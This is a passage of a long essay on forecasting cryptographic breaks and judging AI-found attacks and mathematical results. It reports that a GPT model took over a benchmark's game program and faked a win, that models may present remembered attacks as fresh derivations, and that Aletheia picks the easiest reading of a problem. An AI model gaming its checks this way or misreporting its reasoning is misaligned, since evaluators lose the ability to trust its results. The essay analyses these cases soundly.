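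SIKE's users had to publish the curve that their secret map leads to and also where the map sends two known points. Castryck and Decru's attack combines the extra information about the points with a theorem that Kani proved in 1997 to test guesses about a small part of the key. After a chain of calculations, a correct guess leads to a special kind of surface that a wrong guess almost never produces.

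An attacker can therefore find the key one or two digits at a time. A key of b base-three digits has 3^b possible values, but the attack typically needs only about 9b/4 of these calculations. For 100 digits, that is about 225 calculations instead of about 5 × 10^47 guesses.

There had been some warning. Sutherland writes that the published points had always been a concern, and Castryck and Decru list an earlier attack on versions with unbalanced parameters. Kutas (2022), in *Torsion point attacks on SIDH like cryptosystems*, noted that most of the research cited on SIKE's website dealt with the general problem of finding isogenies, even though SIKE could be insecure while that problem remained hard. That problem still seems to be hard. Testing the old method on smaller copies of SIKE would have given accurate figures for that method, but not for the attack that broke SIKE.

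### What separates the cases

The clearest warning for SHA-1 was a 2005 attack that covered the full function and was about 2,000 times faster than the generic attack. Researchers could improve it by finding message differences that were more likely to cancel out. The biclique attack on AES-128 also covers the full cipher, but it still tests every key, so improvements can only reduce the work per test.

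An attack on the full design still fails in practice if it requires something the attacker will never get, such as the related keys in the attack on AES-256. Hash functions are more exposed because a collision attack involves no secret key, so the attacker can run it entirely on their own machines and benefits from every improvement in hardware.

If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, it would be 39 years before the 2^89 operations in Claude's seven-round AES attack were as feasible as 2^63 are now. But better hardware would not supply the 2^105 chosen plaintexts the attack needs, and the attack would still break only seven rounds.

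A steady drop in the computation an attack needs is a good sign of an approaching break only if the attack is on the full problem, as it was with SHA-1. On a shortened cipher, the same drop may just mean that researchers are perfecting a method that won't work on more rounds. Claude's attack, for example, reduces the computation by a large constant factor but doesn't break any additional rounds.

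SIKE differs from the others because its security relied on algebraic structure, so a single theorem about that structure could remove the exponential growth in an attack's running time without gradual improvements beforehand. These five cases were chosen because they are famous, not sampled at random, so they are more useful for learning what to look for than for estimating probabilities.

### Schneier and Aumasson on safety margins

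Schneier and Aumasson draw opposite conclusions from this kind of history. In *Another New AES Attack* (2009), Schneier argued that if attackers can break n rounds, designers should use two or three times as many. He asked NIST to increase AES from 10, 12 and 14 rounds to 16, 20 and 28, or perhaps more, and repeated the request in 2011. His reason was a new related-key attack on ten rounds of AES-256 that took 2^45 operations, when the best earlier one had taken 2^172. He saw this as more proof of a saying, reportedly from inside the NSA, that attacks always get better and never get worse.

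Aumasson thinks the margins are too large. He proposes nine rounds for AES-128 instead of ten, eight for ChaCha instead of 20, and ten for the hash function SHA-3 instead of 24. This would make ChaCha about 2.5 times faster and AES-128 about 1.1 times faster. He sees attacks on shortened ciphers mostly as failed attempts to break the full ones. He accepts that hardware and programming improve, but argues that a given technique usually gets only a little better and that big advances require a new technique. He also notes that some attacks get worse when someone finds a mistake in them.

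Aumasson edited the summary *Too Much Crypto explained* from a draft by the AI model GPT 5.5. In it, he compares the extra rounds to building every highway bridge to carry a fleet of aircraft carriers, but concedes that future attacks are notoriously hard to predict.

The attack time falls in every row of the AES and ChaCha table with more than one attack, which supports Schneier on the direction of change. But the record does not support a rule that every cipher needs two or three times as many rounds as attackers can break. AES-128 has fallen short of that standard since at least 2013, and nobody has come close to a practical attack on it. In 2019, ten years after Schneier's warning, Aumasson still listed the 2009 result as the best related-key attack on full AES-256. Schneier himself wrote in 2009 that an earlier attack on the full cipher would probably always remain theoretical, so he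 and Aumasson disagree less about the danger than about how many extra rounds to add for safety.

ChaCha is a harder test for Aumasson. In his 2020 slides, he described three ways to interpret the 2^238 attack on seven rounds: the seven-round version is broken, it is risky because the attack might improve, or it is safe because the attack is so impractical. He rejected the first and treated the choice between the other two as a judgement about risk. The attack has since improved by a factor of about 2^90, so the results he called stagnant in 2020 were less settled than they looked. His eight-round version would still be safe in practice, but its margin would now be only half a round.

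His view also fits SIKE and MD5 poorly, since results on weakened variants or inner components of both pointed to real flaws. But he limits his argument to well-studied symmetric designs, meaning ciphers and hash functions that do not use a public key, and acknowledges that more elaborate schemes have failed badly. In one family of elliptic curves, for example, estimated security fell from 128 bits to 59. Within those limits, he has the better case on practical risk. But his proposal for AES-128 would give up a third of the security margin for a speedup of about 10%, which seems a poor trade.

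### Whether AI changes the odds

These records could be a poor guide if AI finds methods that people missed. Matthew Green and Aumasson both expect symmetric ciphers to hold up better than public-key schemes. Green compares designing a symmetric cipher to driving a tractor into quicksand and then burying it under cement. Each round is simple, but repeating it produces a mess that even a more intelligent attacker may not be able to untangle.

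Aumasson adds that the overall construction of these ciphers is usually sound, so attackers must look for statistical patterns in the rounds. They mostly use forms of differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a change in the input affects the output. Researchers have studied these methods for decades and often have to find the patterns by experiment, so he thinks AI models are unlikely to discover an entirely new class of attack. He makes an exception for designs with deliberate algebraic structure, such as the hash function Poseidon.

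Public-key schemes need structure because they rely on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without a secret. People have found only a few mathematical problems that allow this, and Green thinks too few researchers have studied even the older ones to rule out better attacks. The HAWK attack fits his argument, because it combined tools that cryptographers already had.

AES has some structure too. Claude's attack exploited it without reaching more rounds, though Meta's distinguisher for AEGIS-128L did gain two rounds. The key-recovery attack that two models found on SpoC shows that a symmetric scheme can fail at full strength when its overall construction is flawed. The long scrutiny of AES and ChaCha is better evidence that they are safe than the fact that they are symmetric.

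Unreleased AI models have found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December. Aumasson's July 2026 statement that he was confident AI models would not break "any of the established cryptographic schemes" now looks too broad. The companies did not name the schemes and see no immediate threat to the public. They recommend moving to post-quantum standards, which replace public-key systems, so the weaknesses are probably in public-key schemes. If so, the announcement supports the distinction between the two types of cryptography. It also shows that years of human scrutiny can miss weaknesses in widely used schemes. Forecasters should raise their estimates most for schemes with rich algebraic structure, and less for AES and ChaCha.

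### Putting a probability on a full break

A forecaster can turn this into an estimate in five steps.

1. Define the event and the deadline. "Someone recovers a key from full AES-128 in practice by 2036" is a very different forecast from "someone publishes an attack faster than 2^126".
2. Start from the record of similar schemes. Fluri and colleagues count 47 of 183 candidates from NIST competitions with known practical breaks, or about 26%. All except SIKE had left their competitions by the end of the second round. The choice of group matters, which is why Bernstein, in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, compares failure rates separately for all first-round submissions, those still unbroken after that round, and those NIST selected for the next.
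3. Work out how far the best attack on the full problem is from being practical, in time, data and memory. Doubling every 18 months, hardware takes about seven off the time exponent per decade. It does not supply chosen plaintexts or related keys.
4. Estimate the chance of a new method separately. Algebraic structure, extra published information, little outside study or a sudden recent advance should all raise it.
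5. Combine the two chances, and decide in advance which results would change the estimate. For AES-128, an attack on eight rounds that took 2^100 operations should matter much more than another tenfold speedup on seven.

The best attack on full AES-128 takes 2^126 operations. If a rich attacker can manage at most 2^65, the gap is a factor of 2^61, and ten years of better hardware would close only about 2^7 of it. A practical attack within ten years would therefore almost certainly need a method nobody has published, and 1% seems a reasonable estimate of the chance of such an attack. For SHA-1 in 2012, an estimate above 90% would have been reasonable, because the known attack on the full function would already have cost only a few million dollars to carry out.

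SIKE in early July 2022 is the hardest case. It had survived three rounds of competition, which supports a figure well below 26%, but it relied on algebraic structure and published points that were known concerns. Perhaps 10% over the next ten years would have been fair, though that is easier to say in hindsight. The break would still have been a surprise, but a company planning to use SIKE would have had good reason to keep a second scheme ready.

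## What the result tells a forecaster about AI

An attack on seven rounds of AES barely changes the chance that anyone will break the full cipher, but it may still be strong evidence about the AI model that found it. The strength of that evidence depends on what people contributed, what resources the search used, how many other targets the lab tried, and how thoroughly experts had already studied this one.

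### What people contributed

Anthropic published the prompts its researcher used for the AES attack, including the typing errors. The researcher built a system in which Claude Mythos Preview could propose ideas and test them by experiment, then asked it to improve on the best attacks on AES. At first the model would not engage, and it wrote in an early message that "there's nothing easy to find". The researcher told it that models tend to think the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own setup to search for new ideas, and found some that might help against six-round AES.

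The researcher next suggested seven rounds and sent only three more substantive messages, telling the model to look for new attacks instead of simple ones, to stay with AES when it was going to switch to another cipher, and to ignore "low hanging fruit". Three days after the last message, the model found the attack's central idea.

These messages contain no cryptography, but they do contain research judgement. Left alone, the model would have given up or moved to another target, but the researcher kept it working on a problem worth solving. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* also notes that the model did not decide for itself to study AES or publish a result. A forecaster should credit the model with the idea but not with choosing the problem or persisting with it. The origin of the idea is unusually well documented, because Anthropic also released the model's reasoning from the session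 in which it rejected several other transformations before reaching the one that worked.

For HAWK, the operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The operator's advice was mostly about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. Published mathematics probably helped more, because Van Gent and Pulles had already proved that a suitable symmetry would weaken HAWK, which narrowed what the model had to look for. Specialists had the same proof but had not found the symmetry.

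Other researchers have also seen models give up too early. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, a team led from Tsinghua University uses the term "authority hallucination" for cases where a model reads that one route is blocked and concludes that the whole problem is impossible. To counter this, the team has one agent challenge such conclusions and starts new agents that have no record of the earlier failures. If a few encouraging words or a change of setup can lead to a discovery by a model that had refused, a failed run is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

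### What the search cost

Anthropic estimates that each attack cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and check. The AES attack took about a week and a billion output tokens, which are the word fragments a model writes. At that price, a lab could attempt similar attacks on a hundred schemes for about $10 million.

Those figures leave out the hundreds of hours that Nasr and Carlini spent checking the AES attack. The model took only tens of hours to come up with the attack's core idea. Forecasters who look only at how fast models produce results will therefore expect confirmed results too soon, unless checking speeds up as well.

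The cost can be much lower. The Tsinghua team reports thirteen practical results for under $1,000 in model fees. One is a collision for a six-round version of Keccak, which solved a public challenge open since 2011. The estimated work fell from about 2^80 to 2^49. The team says that people only set the targets, provided the computers and occasionally suggested a new angle when the agents were stuck. But one of those people was Xiaoyun Wang, who led the team that broke MD5 in 2004, and an expert's choice of target helps a lot. The $1,000 also excludes the computing needed to run the attacks. It covers only the thirteen successes, and the team's spending on failed attempts is unknown.

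### Failed attempts and earlier scrutiny

A success means less if it is the best of many attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a publishable attack on any one scheme. A lab that tries 50 schemes then has a 92% chance of at least one success. Readers who see only that success will think the model is far more reliable than it is.

Anthropic calls the HAWK and AES attacks the strongest it has found and mentions results on five other ciphers and hash functions, but it doesn't say how many schemes the model failed to attack. Aumasson points out that the model found no stronger attack on AES, and thinks this may be more significant than the attack it did find. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, by Olejnik and Naskrecki, gives a fuller record, reporting both the eight constructions that failed and three targets that yielded no attack. It also warns that almost none of the lines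 of attack a model suggests survive an exact test.

An improvement is more surprising when people have already looked for one and failed. AES is the most studied block cipher, and the 2013 attack on its seven-round version was the best of its kind for 13 years, so even a modest improvement is surprising. HAWK had been through two rounds of expert review in two years, so a large gain on it is less surprising than the same gain on AES would be, but more surprising than one on a scheme that was eliminated early from its competition and that cryptographers then ignored.

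### CryptanalysisBench

A benchmark reduces the selection problem because researchers fix the list of targets in advance and count the failures. Fluri and colleagues took most of their 191 targets from four NIST competitions. Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical breaks, and Tier 2 contains 142 with no known attack fast enough to run in the test. A challenge set adds shortened versions of seven well-known ciphers, such as seven-round AES, for which the best known attacks take more than 2^60 operations.

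Each Tier 2 scheme appears at full strength, and most also appear in easy, medium and hard versions. For AES and ChaCha, the researchers used the shortened versions that cryptographers usually study. For most of the others, Claude Opus 4.8 read the specification and proposed smaller parameters, aiming for versions that would take 2^30 to 2^40, 2^40 to 2^60, or 2^60 to 2^80 operations to break. The labels are approximate because confirming that a version falls in its intended range is hard.

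To succeed, a model has to win a security game, which has exact rules about what an attacker may ask and what counts as a win. A separate program holds the secrets and answers only permitted queries. The model gets two hours to study the scheme's code and write an attack script, which then has up to two hours to win against fresh secrets. In games where a random guess is right half the time, the script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 tries. The benchmark also has to enforce these rules securely. In an earlier version, a GPT model took over the program running the game and faked a win, which the checker accepted.

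Each of the five models had two attempts at every task, and one success was enough.

| Model | Tier 1, of 49 | Tier 2 at full strength | Tier 2 in any version | Easy versions broken by real cryptanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 (65%) | 6 | 24 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 (73%) | 8 | 37 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 (76%) | 9 | 29 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 (76%) | 10 | 31 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 (86%) | 12 | 61 | 38 |

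The full-strength column needs the most careful reading. The models broke 14 different schemes at full strength. Ten had bugs in the reference code, the program that designers publish with a scheme, and two had gaps in their specifications. Only two had flaws in the design itself. One was SpoC, and two of the models recovered its key with two queries. The other was KINDI, an encryption scheme. Its designers left out a standard safety check because they thought they had proved that only one ciphertext could produce each key. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong, because slightly altered ciphertexts could produce the same key, and used this flaw to recover the secret key.

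In the scaled-down results, eight or nine of each model's wins exploited flaws introduced by shrinking the schemes. If each win was on a different scheme, these account for at least a third of the 24 schemes GLM-5.2 broke but only about a seventh of Mythos 5's 61. Such flaws raise weaker models' scores proportionally more, so the raw totals understate the relative gap between models. On the hard versions, Mythos 5 broke about eight schemes by real cryptanalysis, while the other models broke about one each.

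Scores also depend on how much time the model has. With sixteen hours instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the Tier 1 schemes, including SIKE after almost nine hours, and 75 in Tier 2. Fifty-seven Tier 2 tasks went from failure to success. In about 49 of them, the model had already found the weakness in the shorter run and needed the extra time to find a workable method or to write and run the code. A forecaster who treated the two-hour score as the limit of the model's understanding would have been wrong about most of those tasks.

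### Recall or rediscovery

Every scheme in Tier 1 has a published break, so a model might have learned the attack in training. Fluri and colleagues read the models' working to see where each attack came from. About 78% of each model's wins exploited the scheme's design, and the rest relied on bugs in the reference code. But exploiting the design does not prove that the model worked out the attack itself. On the old cipher FEAL-4, the Claude models recognised the textbook attack almost at once, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never mentioned it and gave the equations to a general-purpose solver.

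The instructions forbid the models from using remembered solutions, which makes the result harder to interpret. On one scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that "known attacks exist" and that it had to work from first principles. A model can appear to comply by presenting a remembered attack as a new derivation, so its written reasoning may overstate how much it rediscovered.

A better test uses an attack that nobody had published when the models were trained. AIMer is a signature scheme that won a Korean competition. An efficient attack on its core appeared in May 2026, after the training cutoffs the models' developers report. The attacker sees the results of using one secret with many different public values, and the task gets harder with fewer values. Four of the six models tested recovered the secret in at least one setting, and two of those needed only 25 values. None succeeded with 15 or 11 values,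 where the published attack still works. None reproduced that attack even with over a hundred values, where it runs in under a minute.

The models therefore found simpler attacks of their own but missed the best human idea. A single attempt can also give a noisy result. Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 values and failed with no limit on the number, although it could have passed the second test by using only 25.

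In another test, Fluri and colleagues gave three models a description of the known attack for each Tier 1 scheme. Opus 4.8 improved from 36 wins to 45, but Sonnet 5 gained only three and Mythos 5 only two. On nearly half of the tasks they solved, the models never opened the description. Knowing the published attack therefore made little difference to the strongest model, and most of its remaining failures were in turning an attack into working code. That makes memorisation a weaker explanation for its score, though still a possible one.

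### MiniMax's November results

On 20 November 2026, MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported Tier 2 results from an internal model, using the same setup. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that the company also released the papers and code, so others can run the attacks to check them.

The model found collisions in the full hash function Waterfall-256 in 0.045 seconds on one processor core, and in Blender-256 in at most 2.3 seconds. It also broke two encryption schemes, LOCKER and ROLLO-I. For LOCKER, it reduced the table of equations that an attacker must solve from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes, then recovered the shared secret in two seconds. MiniMax counts these results separately from more than a dozen bugs in reference code. One of those bugs was a single mistyped symbol that let anyone forge signatures in a scheme called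 DRS.

A running time of 0.045 seconds shows that Waterfall is very weak, but not that the weakness was hard to find. Neither Waterfall nor Blender reached the second round of NIST's hash competition, and cryptographers have little reason to study a rejected design. A specialist who looked might have found the same flaws in a few weeks. The LOCKER result is better evidence of skill, because the model had to take a calculation that was too large for an ordinary computer and make it fit on one.

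The comparison with July is more informative than the speed. In Fluri and colleagues' tests, models had broken Blender and LOCKER only through bugs in the code, and Mythos 5 had broken Waterfall only in scaled-down versions. Four months later, a model from another company, MiniMax, broke the full designs of all three. For these schemes, success on an easier version came before success on the full problem. They may be unusual, though, because MiniMax presents them as examples, which do not show how many Tier 2 designs its model failed to break.

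### Callas's objection

Some experts were unimpressed by the AES attack. In *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Callas (2026) called the result real but said it would not be publishable if a human had done it. He compared the model to a dog that plays checkers, which is surprising even though the dog always loses.

Callas is right that the attack has no practical use, but his judgement about publication seems too harsh. Bao, Guo and colleagues wrote a paper on a closely related improvement at about the same time, so at least one group of specialists thought the idea worth publishing. Aumasson also considers the result noteworthy however it was found, because new results on AES are rare. Callas compares the attack with an older one on full AES-256, but that appears to be the related-key attack, which assumes a much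 more powerful attacker. His objection doesn't apply to HAWK, whose designers withdrew their scheme because of what the model found.

Callas also expects AI systems to improve, and the trend is the best answer to his joke. Anthropic writes that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. Fluri and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 broke no Tier 1 schemes, Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, Sonnet 4.6 broke 34 and Mythos 5 broke 42. The share of breaks that exploited a scheme's design also rose, from just over half for Sonnet 4.5 to about four-fifths for Mythos 5.

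Most of the increase came between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, so progress was not steady. Tier 1 has little room left to show improvement, so a forecaster should watch the hard versions and the design flaws at full strength. Published scores may also lag behind the best models. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

### Aumasson's forecast

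On 31 July, three days after Anthropic's announcement, Aumasson wrote that he was confident that language models would not break any established cryptographic scheme. He based this forecast on the strength of the ciphers, which experts have spent thousands of hours attacking, mostly without success and so without publishing anything. He does not think the models are weak. Earlier in the year he had asked language models to look for mistakes in the security proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading cryptography conference, and they found problems in most of the proofs.

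The sentence is hard to score as a forecast because it has no deadline or probability and does not define "break" or "established". The title of his post limits the claim to symmetric cryptography, but the sentence covers every established scheme. His reasons support the narrower claim much better, since nearly all of them are about symmetric designs.

It is unclear whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December refute either forecast, because the companies withheld the details. If the attacks lower a public-key scheme from 128 bits of security to 100, the scheme would be "wounded" on Aumasson's own scale, and he could fairly say that nothing established has been broken. If the attacks let someone recover keys in practice, the broad forecast has failed. In either case, the narrow forecast still holds unless the affected schemes are symmetric. The companies also haven't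 disclosed how many schemes they examined, what the work cost or how much people contributed, so the announcement is little evidence of how often models succeed.

### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that, by the end of 2027, someone will publish an attack found mainly by AI that lowers the security level of a widely used scheme at full strength by at least 20 bits. The forecaster considers a fast scenario, in which AI models match leading specialists at finding design flaws by that date, and a slow scenario, in which they do not.

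In early July 2026, the forecaster gives the fast scenario a probability of 30%. The event has a 40% chance in the fast scenario and 5% in the slow one, so its overall probability is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 16%.

The forecaster then judges how many times likelier each piece of evidence would be in the fast scenario than in the slow one.

| Evidence | Times likelier | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
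| AES attack | 1.5 | Heavily studied target and an idea that came from the model, but a small gain and a researcher who would not let it stop |
| HAWK attack | 3 | Large loss of security at full size and no specialist involved, but earlier work showed what to look for |
| CryptanalysisBench | 1.5 | Clear improvement between models with failures counted, but only two design flaws at full strength |
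| MiniMax and Tsinghua results | 1.5 | Other groups succeeded too, one of them cheaply, but on little-studied or shortened schemes |

Multiplying these gives about 10, which would raise the probability of the fast scenario from 30% to 81%. But the evidence overlaps. Anthropic's researchers had a part in the first three items, and the same family of models produced much of the evidence. The forecaster therefore uses 5 instead of 10, which changes the odds from 3:7 to 15:7. That makes the fast scenario 68% likely and the event about 29% likely.

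The December announcement raises the estimate further. The forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the undisclosed weaknesses are large enough to count, and a 60% chance that someone will publish the details by the end of 2027, which gives a 42% chance of both. The earlier 29% still applies to the remaining 58%, which adds about 17 points and brings the total to just under 60%. Most of this increase depends on two guesses about facts the companies have withheld, so the forecaster should expect to revise the estimate sharply once the companies name the schemes.

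The same evidence changes the forecast for full AES-128 much less. A forecaster who put the chance of a practical key recovery within ten years at 0.5% in early July might now say 1%, because models have become better at finding new methods in general. The forecaster has little reason to go higher, since a billion tokens of work on AES produced a faster attack on seven rounds and none on eight.

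## Applying the scale to mathematics

Mathematicians also publish many results on weakened versions of a problem. The closest match to a reduced-round attack is a proof of a special case. The Hadamard conjecture, for example, is about square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. It states that such a grid, called a Hadamard matrix, exists for every size divisible by four. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists a Hadamard matrix of size 668 among recent AI results. This had been the smallest unsolved size since 2005. Anyone can check the matrix, but it settles only one of infinitely many sizes.

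A disproof can also leave a special case open. The Jacobian conjecture, about maps built from polynomials in any number of dimensions, was disproved in 2026, which settled the problem as stated. But according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains wide open. A counterexample in two dimensions would extend to higher ones, but a counterexample in higher dimensions need not give one in two.

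Other results improve a bound. The zeros of the zeta function determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all of these zeros except some well-understood ones lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. No one has proved this, but mathematicians have proved that at least a certain share of the zeros lie there, and have since raised that share.

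A conditional proof assumes something that nobody has proved. In 1973, Montgomery showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros are simple, meaning that they do not coincide with other zeros. The assumption works like the related keys in the attack on AES-256, except that someone may later prove it, making the result unconditional.

The last kind of weakening is the easiest to miss. A question may have an easier reading that its author did not intend, and a proof can be correct only for that reading.

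### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website collects the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed across his papers. According to Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, "open" on that site roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one.

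In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent works. One part writes a solution, another checks it for mistakes and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the agent reaches a limit on attempts.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
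| Answers that Aletheia's own checker thought might be correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct under some reading of the question | 63 |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 |
| New, at least in part | 4 |

Mathematicians who were mostly not specialists in the problem's area first narrowed the pool of answers quickly, at the risk of some misjudgements. Specialists then examined the answers that remained. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended.

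The 13 answers that met the intent are 6.5% of the 200 graded, but less than 2% of the 700 problems attempted. Almost four times as many proofs, 50, were valid but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues note that the January 2026 version of the underlying model was substantially stronger, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Problem 124

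Problem 124 on Bloom's list shows how much an easier reading can change a problem. It concerns sets of different whole numbers, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), taken over every number d in the set, add up to at least 1. One such set is 3, 4 and 7, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of numbers in the set, with each power of each number used at most once.

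The difficulty depends on whether d^0, which equals 1, counts as a power. If it does, the proof takes a few lines. List all the powers in order of size, and let M be any power after the initial 1s. For each d, the first power of d not listed before M is at least M, so the powers of d before M sum to at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these sums for every d gives at least M − 1. Each power is therefore at most one more than the sum of everything before it, and if a list starts with 1 and has this property, every whole number is a sum of terms from it.

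In 1996, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked a harder question, in which the powers start at a higher exponent and the chosen numbers have no common factor. For 3, 4 and 7 without 1s, the same calculation guarantees only that the earlier powers add up to at least M − 4. That can leave gaps, so the short proof no longer works.

In 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the easy version, and Lean checked the proof. Erdős had also stated the problem without the extra conditions, so the proof answers a question he wrote down, but it doesn't answer the 1996 question. A reader who saw only "Erdős problem solved, proof verified by computer" could not have known which version had been proved.

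Feng and colleagues observe that Aletheia tends to interpret a problem in whichever way makes it easiest to answer, even when an expert would see immediately that nobody intended that reading. They compare this to reward hacking, where an AI system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Its interpretation can also vary between runs. On FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians released in February 2026, one run of Aletheia misread the fifth problem, while another run with a different base model solved it.

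### Four new answers out of thirteen

Aletheia's 13 answers that met the intent included full solutions to two problems, numbers 652 and 1051, and partial solutions to two more. Another four were its own solutions to problems that mathematicians later discovered had already been solved. The remaining five identified published solutions that Bloom's site had missed.

One of the rediscovered problems, number 397, is nearly identical to a question on China's 2012 team selection exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another, number 1089, follows from a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known they were answering Erdős. The researchers read Aletheia's working and found no sign that it had copied these solutions, but they could not rule out that it had learned them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

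They think many of these problems stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. A date of 1980 next to a problem doesn't show how many people have tried to solve it since. The same caution applied to MiniMax's attacks on hash functions that had left their competition early.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects AI-assisted claims about open problems from across mathematics, and warns against treating its list as a definitive count of problems solved. A forecaster's plot of solved Erdős problems over time has the same limitation, because it mixes new proofs, solutions found in the literature, and solutions to easier readings of the problems.

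### Grading autonomy and significance separately

Feng and colleagues propose giving each result two grades. The first is for autonomy, and is modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars:

- **H:** people produced the core mathematics, and the AI helped with minor parts.
- **C:** people and the AI both made essential contributions.
- **A:** the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

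The second grade rates mathematical significance. Level 0 is negligible novelty, about the standard of an olympiad problem or a student exercise. Level 1 is a new result too slight for a research paper. Level 2 covers anything a reputable journal would publish, and Level 3 is a major advance of the kind that appears in the top five general journals. Level 4 is for landmarks such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

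The first five placements below are from Feng and colleagues. The last two apply their criteria to later results.

| Result | Autonomy | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 | A | 0 |
| Erdős problem 1051 | A | 1 |
| Generalisation of problem 1051 | C | 2 |
| Formulas for "eigenweights", constants in arithmetic geometry | A | 2 |
| Better bound for a type of decision algorithm | H | 2 |
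| Two-thirds of zeta's zeros on the critical line | A | Probably 3 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | C | 4 |

In March 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to Level 3. If the grade for the two-thirds bound is right, one appeared within about five months.

Level 2 is very wide because the researchers wanted to avoid ranking human mathematicians' papers against one another, so an A2 result may be a minor paper or an influential one. Level 3 depends on journals' decisions. Peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year, so anyone grading a new result has to guess what an editor would decide, which is why the grade for the zeta result includes the word "probably".

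Epoch AI, a research group, has a simpler scheme for its own list of open problems, rating each as "moderately interesting", a "solid result", a "major advance" or a "breakthrough". The ratings do not cover autonomy, but Epoch assigns them while the problems are still open, so nobody can inflate a problem's importance after a favourite model has solved it. It would probably be best to keep the two grades but rate significance in advance, as Epoch does, and autonomy afterwards.

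A computer-checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but it does not settle either grade. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems, with Lean proofs for all of them. Only specialists can judge how much each of those theorems matters.

To support the autonomy grade, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing a "human-AI interaction card", a short table of who did what, with links to the full prompts and outputs. The card for the generalisation of problem 1051 makes the C grade easy to check. It records that Aletheia solved the original problem, which involves products of two neighbouring terms in a sequence. People then extended the result to longer products and asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". Gemini Deep Think, the model behind Aletheia, proposed one with different powers of the terms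 but gave only informal reasons for it. People weakened one of the theorem's conditions, proved the result and found examples showing that it could not be improved.

The card for the eigenweights paper has just three questions, each followed by a fully correct answer. It makes the agent, Aletheia, look more reliable than it is because it omits the other problems Aletheia tried. The paper came out of a wider set of tests, and Aletheia made no progress by itself on most of the problems in that set. A card would be more useful to forecasters if it included the number of failed attempts.

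### How Claude reached two-thirds

The proven share of zeros on the critical line rose slowly, from a third in 1974 to just over two-fifths in 1989 and five-twelfths (about 41.7%) in 2020. In August 2026, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) raised it to 67.25%.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to Anthropic, the model tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, while he mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, about a thirtieth as many as the AES attack used.

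Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* describes the work of one of those copies. Claude, not a person, had told it what to investigate. The copy found that the suggested route did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a different way to claim a bound of one-half. This is strong evidence for an A grade. The model also chose to work on the bound, whereas in the AES work a researcher had to keep it on the chosen problem.

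The proof builds a matrix, a square table of numbers, from the N zeros whose heights lie between some large number T and 2T. The entries on its diagonal add up to about N, and the squares of all its entries add up to about 4N/3. Mathematicians can calculate the second total from the prime numbers without knowing where the zeros are.

Each zero on the critical line adds a positive piece to the matrix. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair adds one positive and one negative piece. Earlier arguments of this kind needed every piece to be positive, which is why Montgomery had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. Claude found an inequality that allows for the negative pieces. It shows that the number of simple zeros on the line is at least

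4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3

apart from an error that becomes negligible as T grows. A better choice of the functions used to build the matrix replaces 4/3 with about 1.3275, which gives 67.25%.

Claude's inequality combined the work of several mathematicians. Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, had shown that much of Montgomery's method works without the Riemann hypothesis. Bombieri had already connected the negative pieces with zeros off the critical line. As with HAWK, people had published most of what the model needed.

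### Why the bound could not reach the hypothesis

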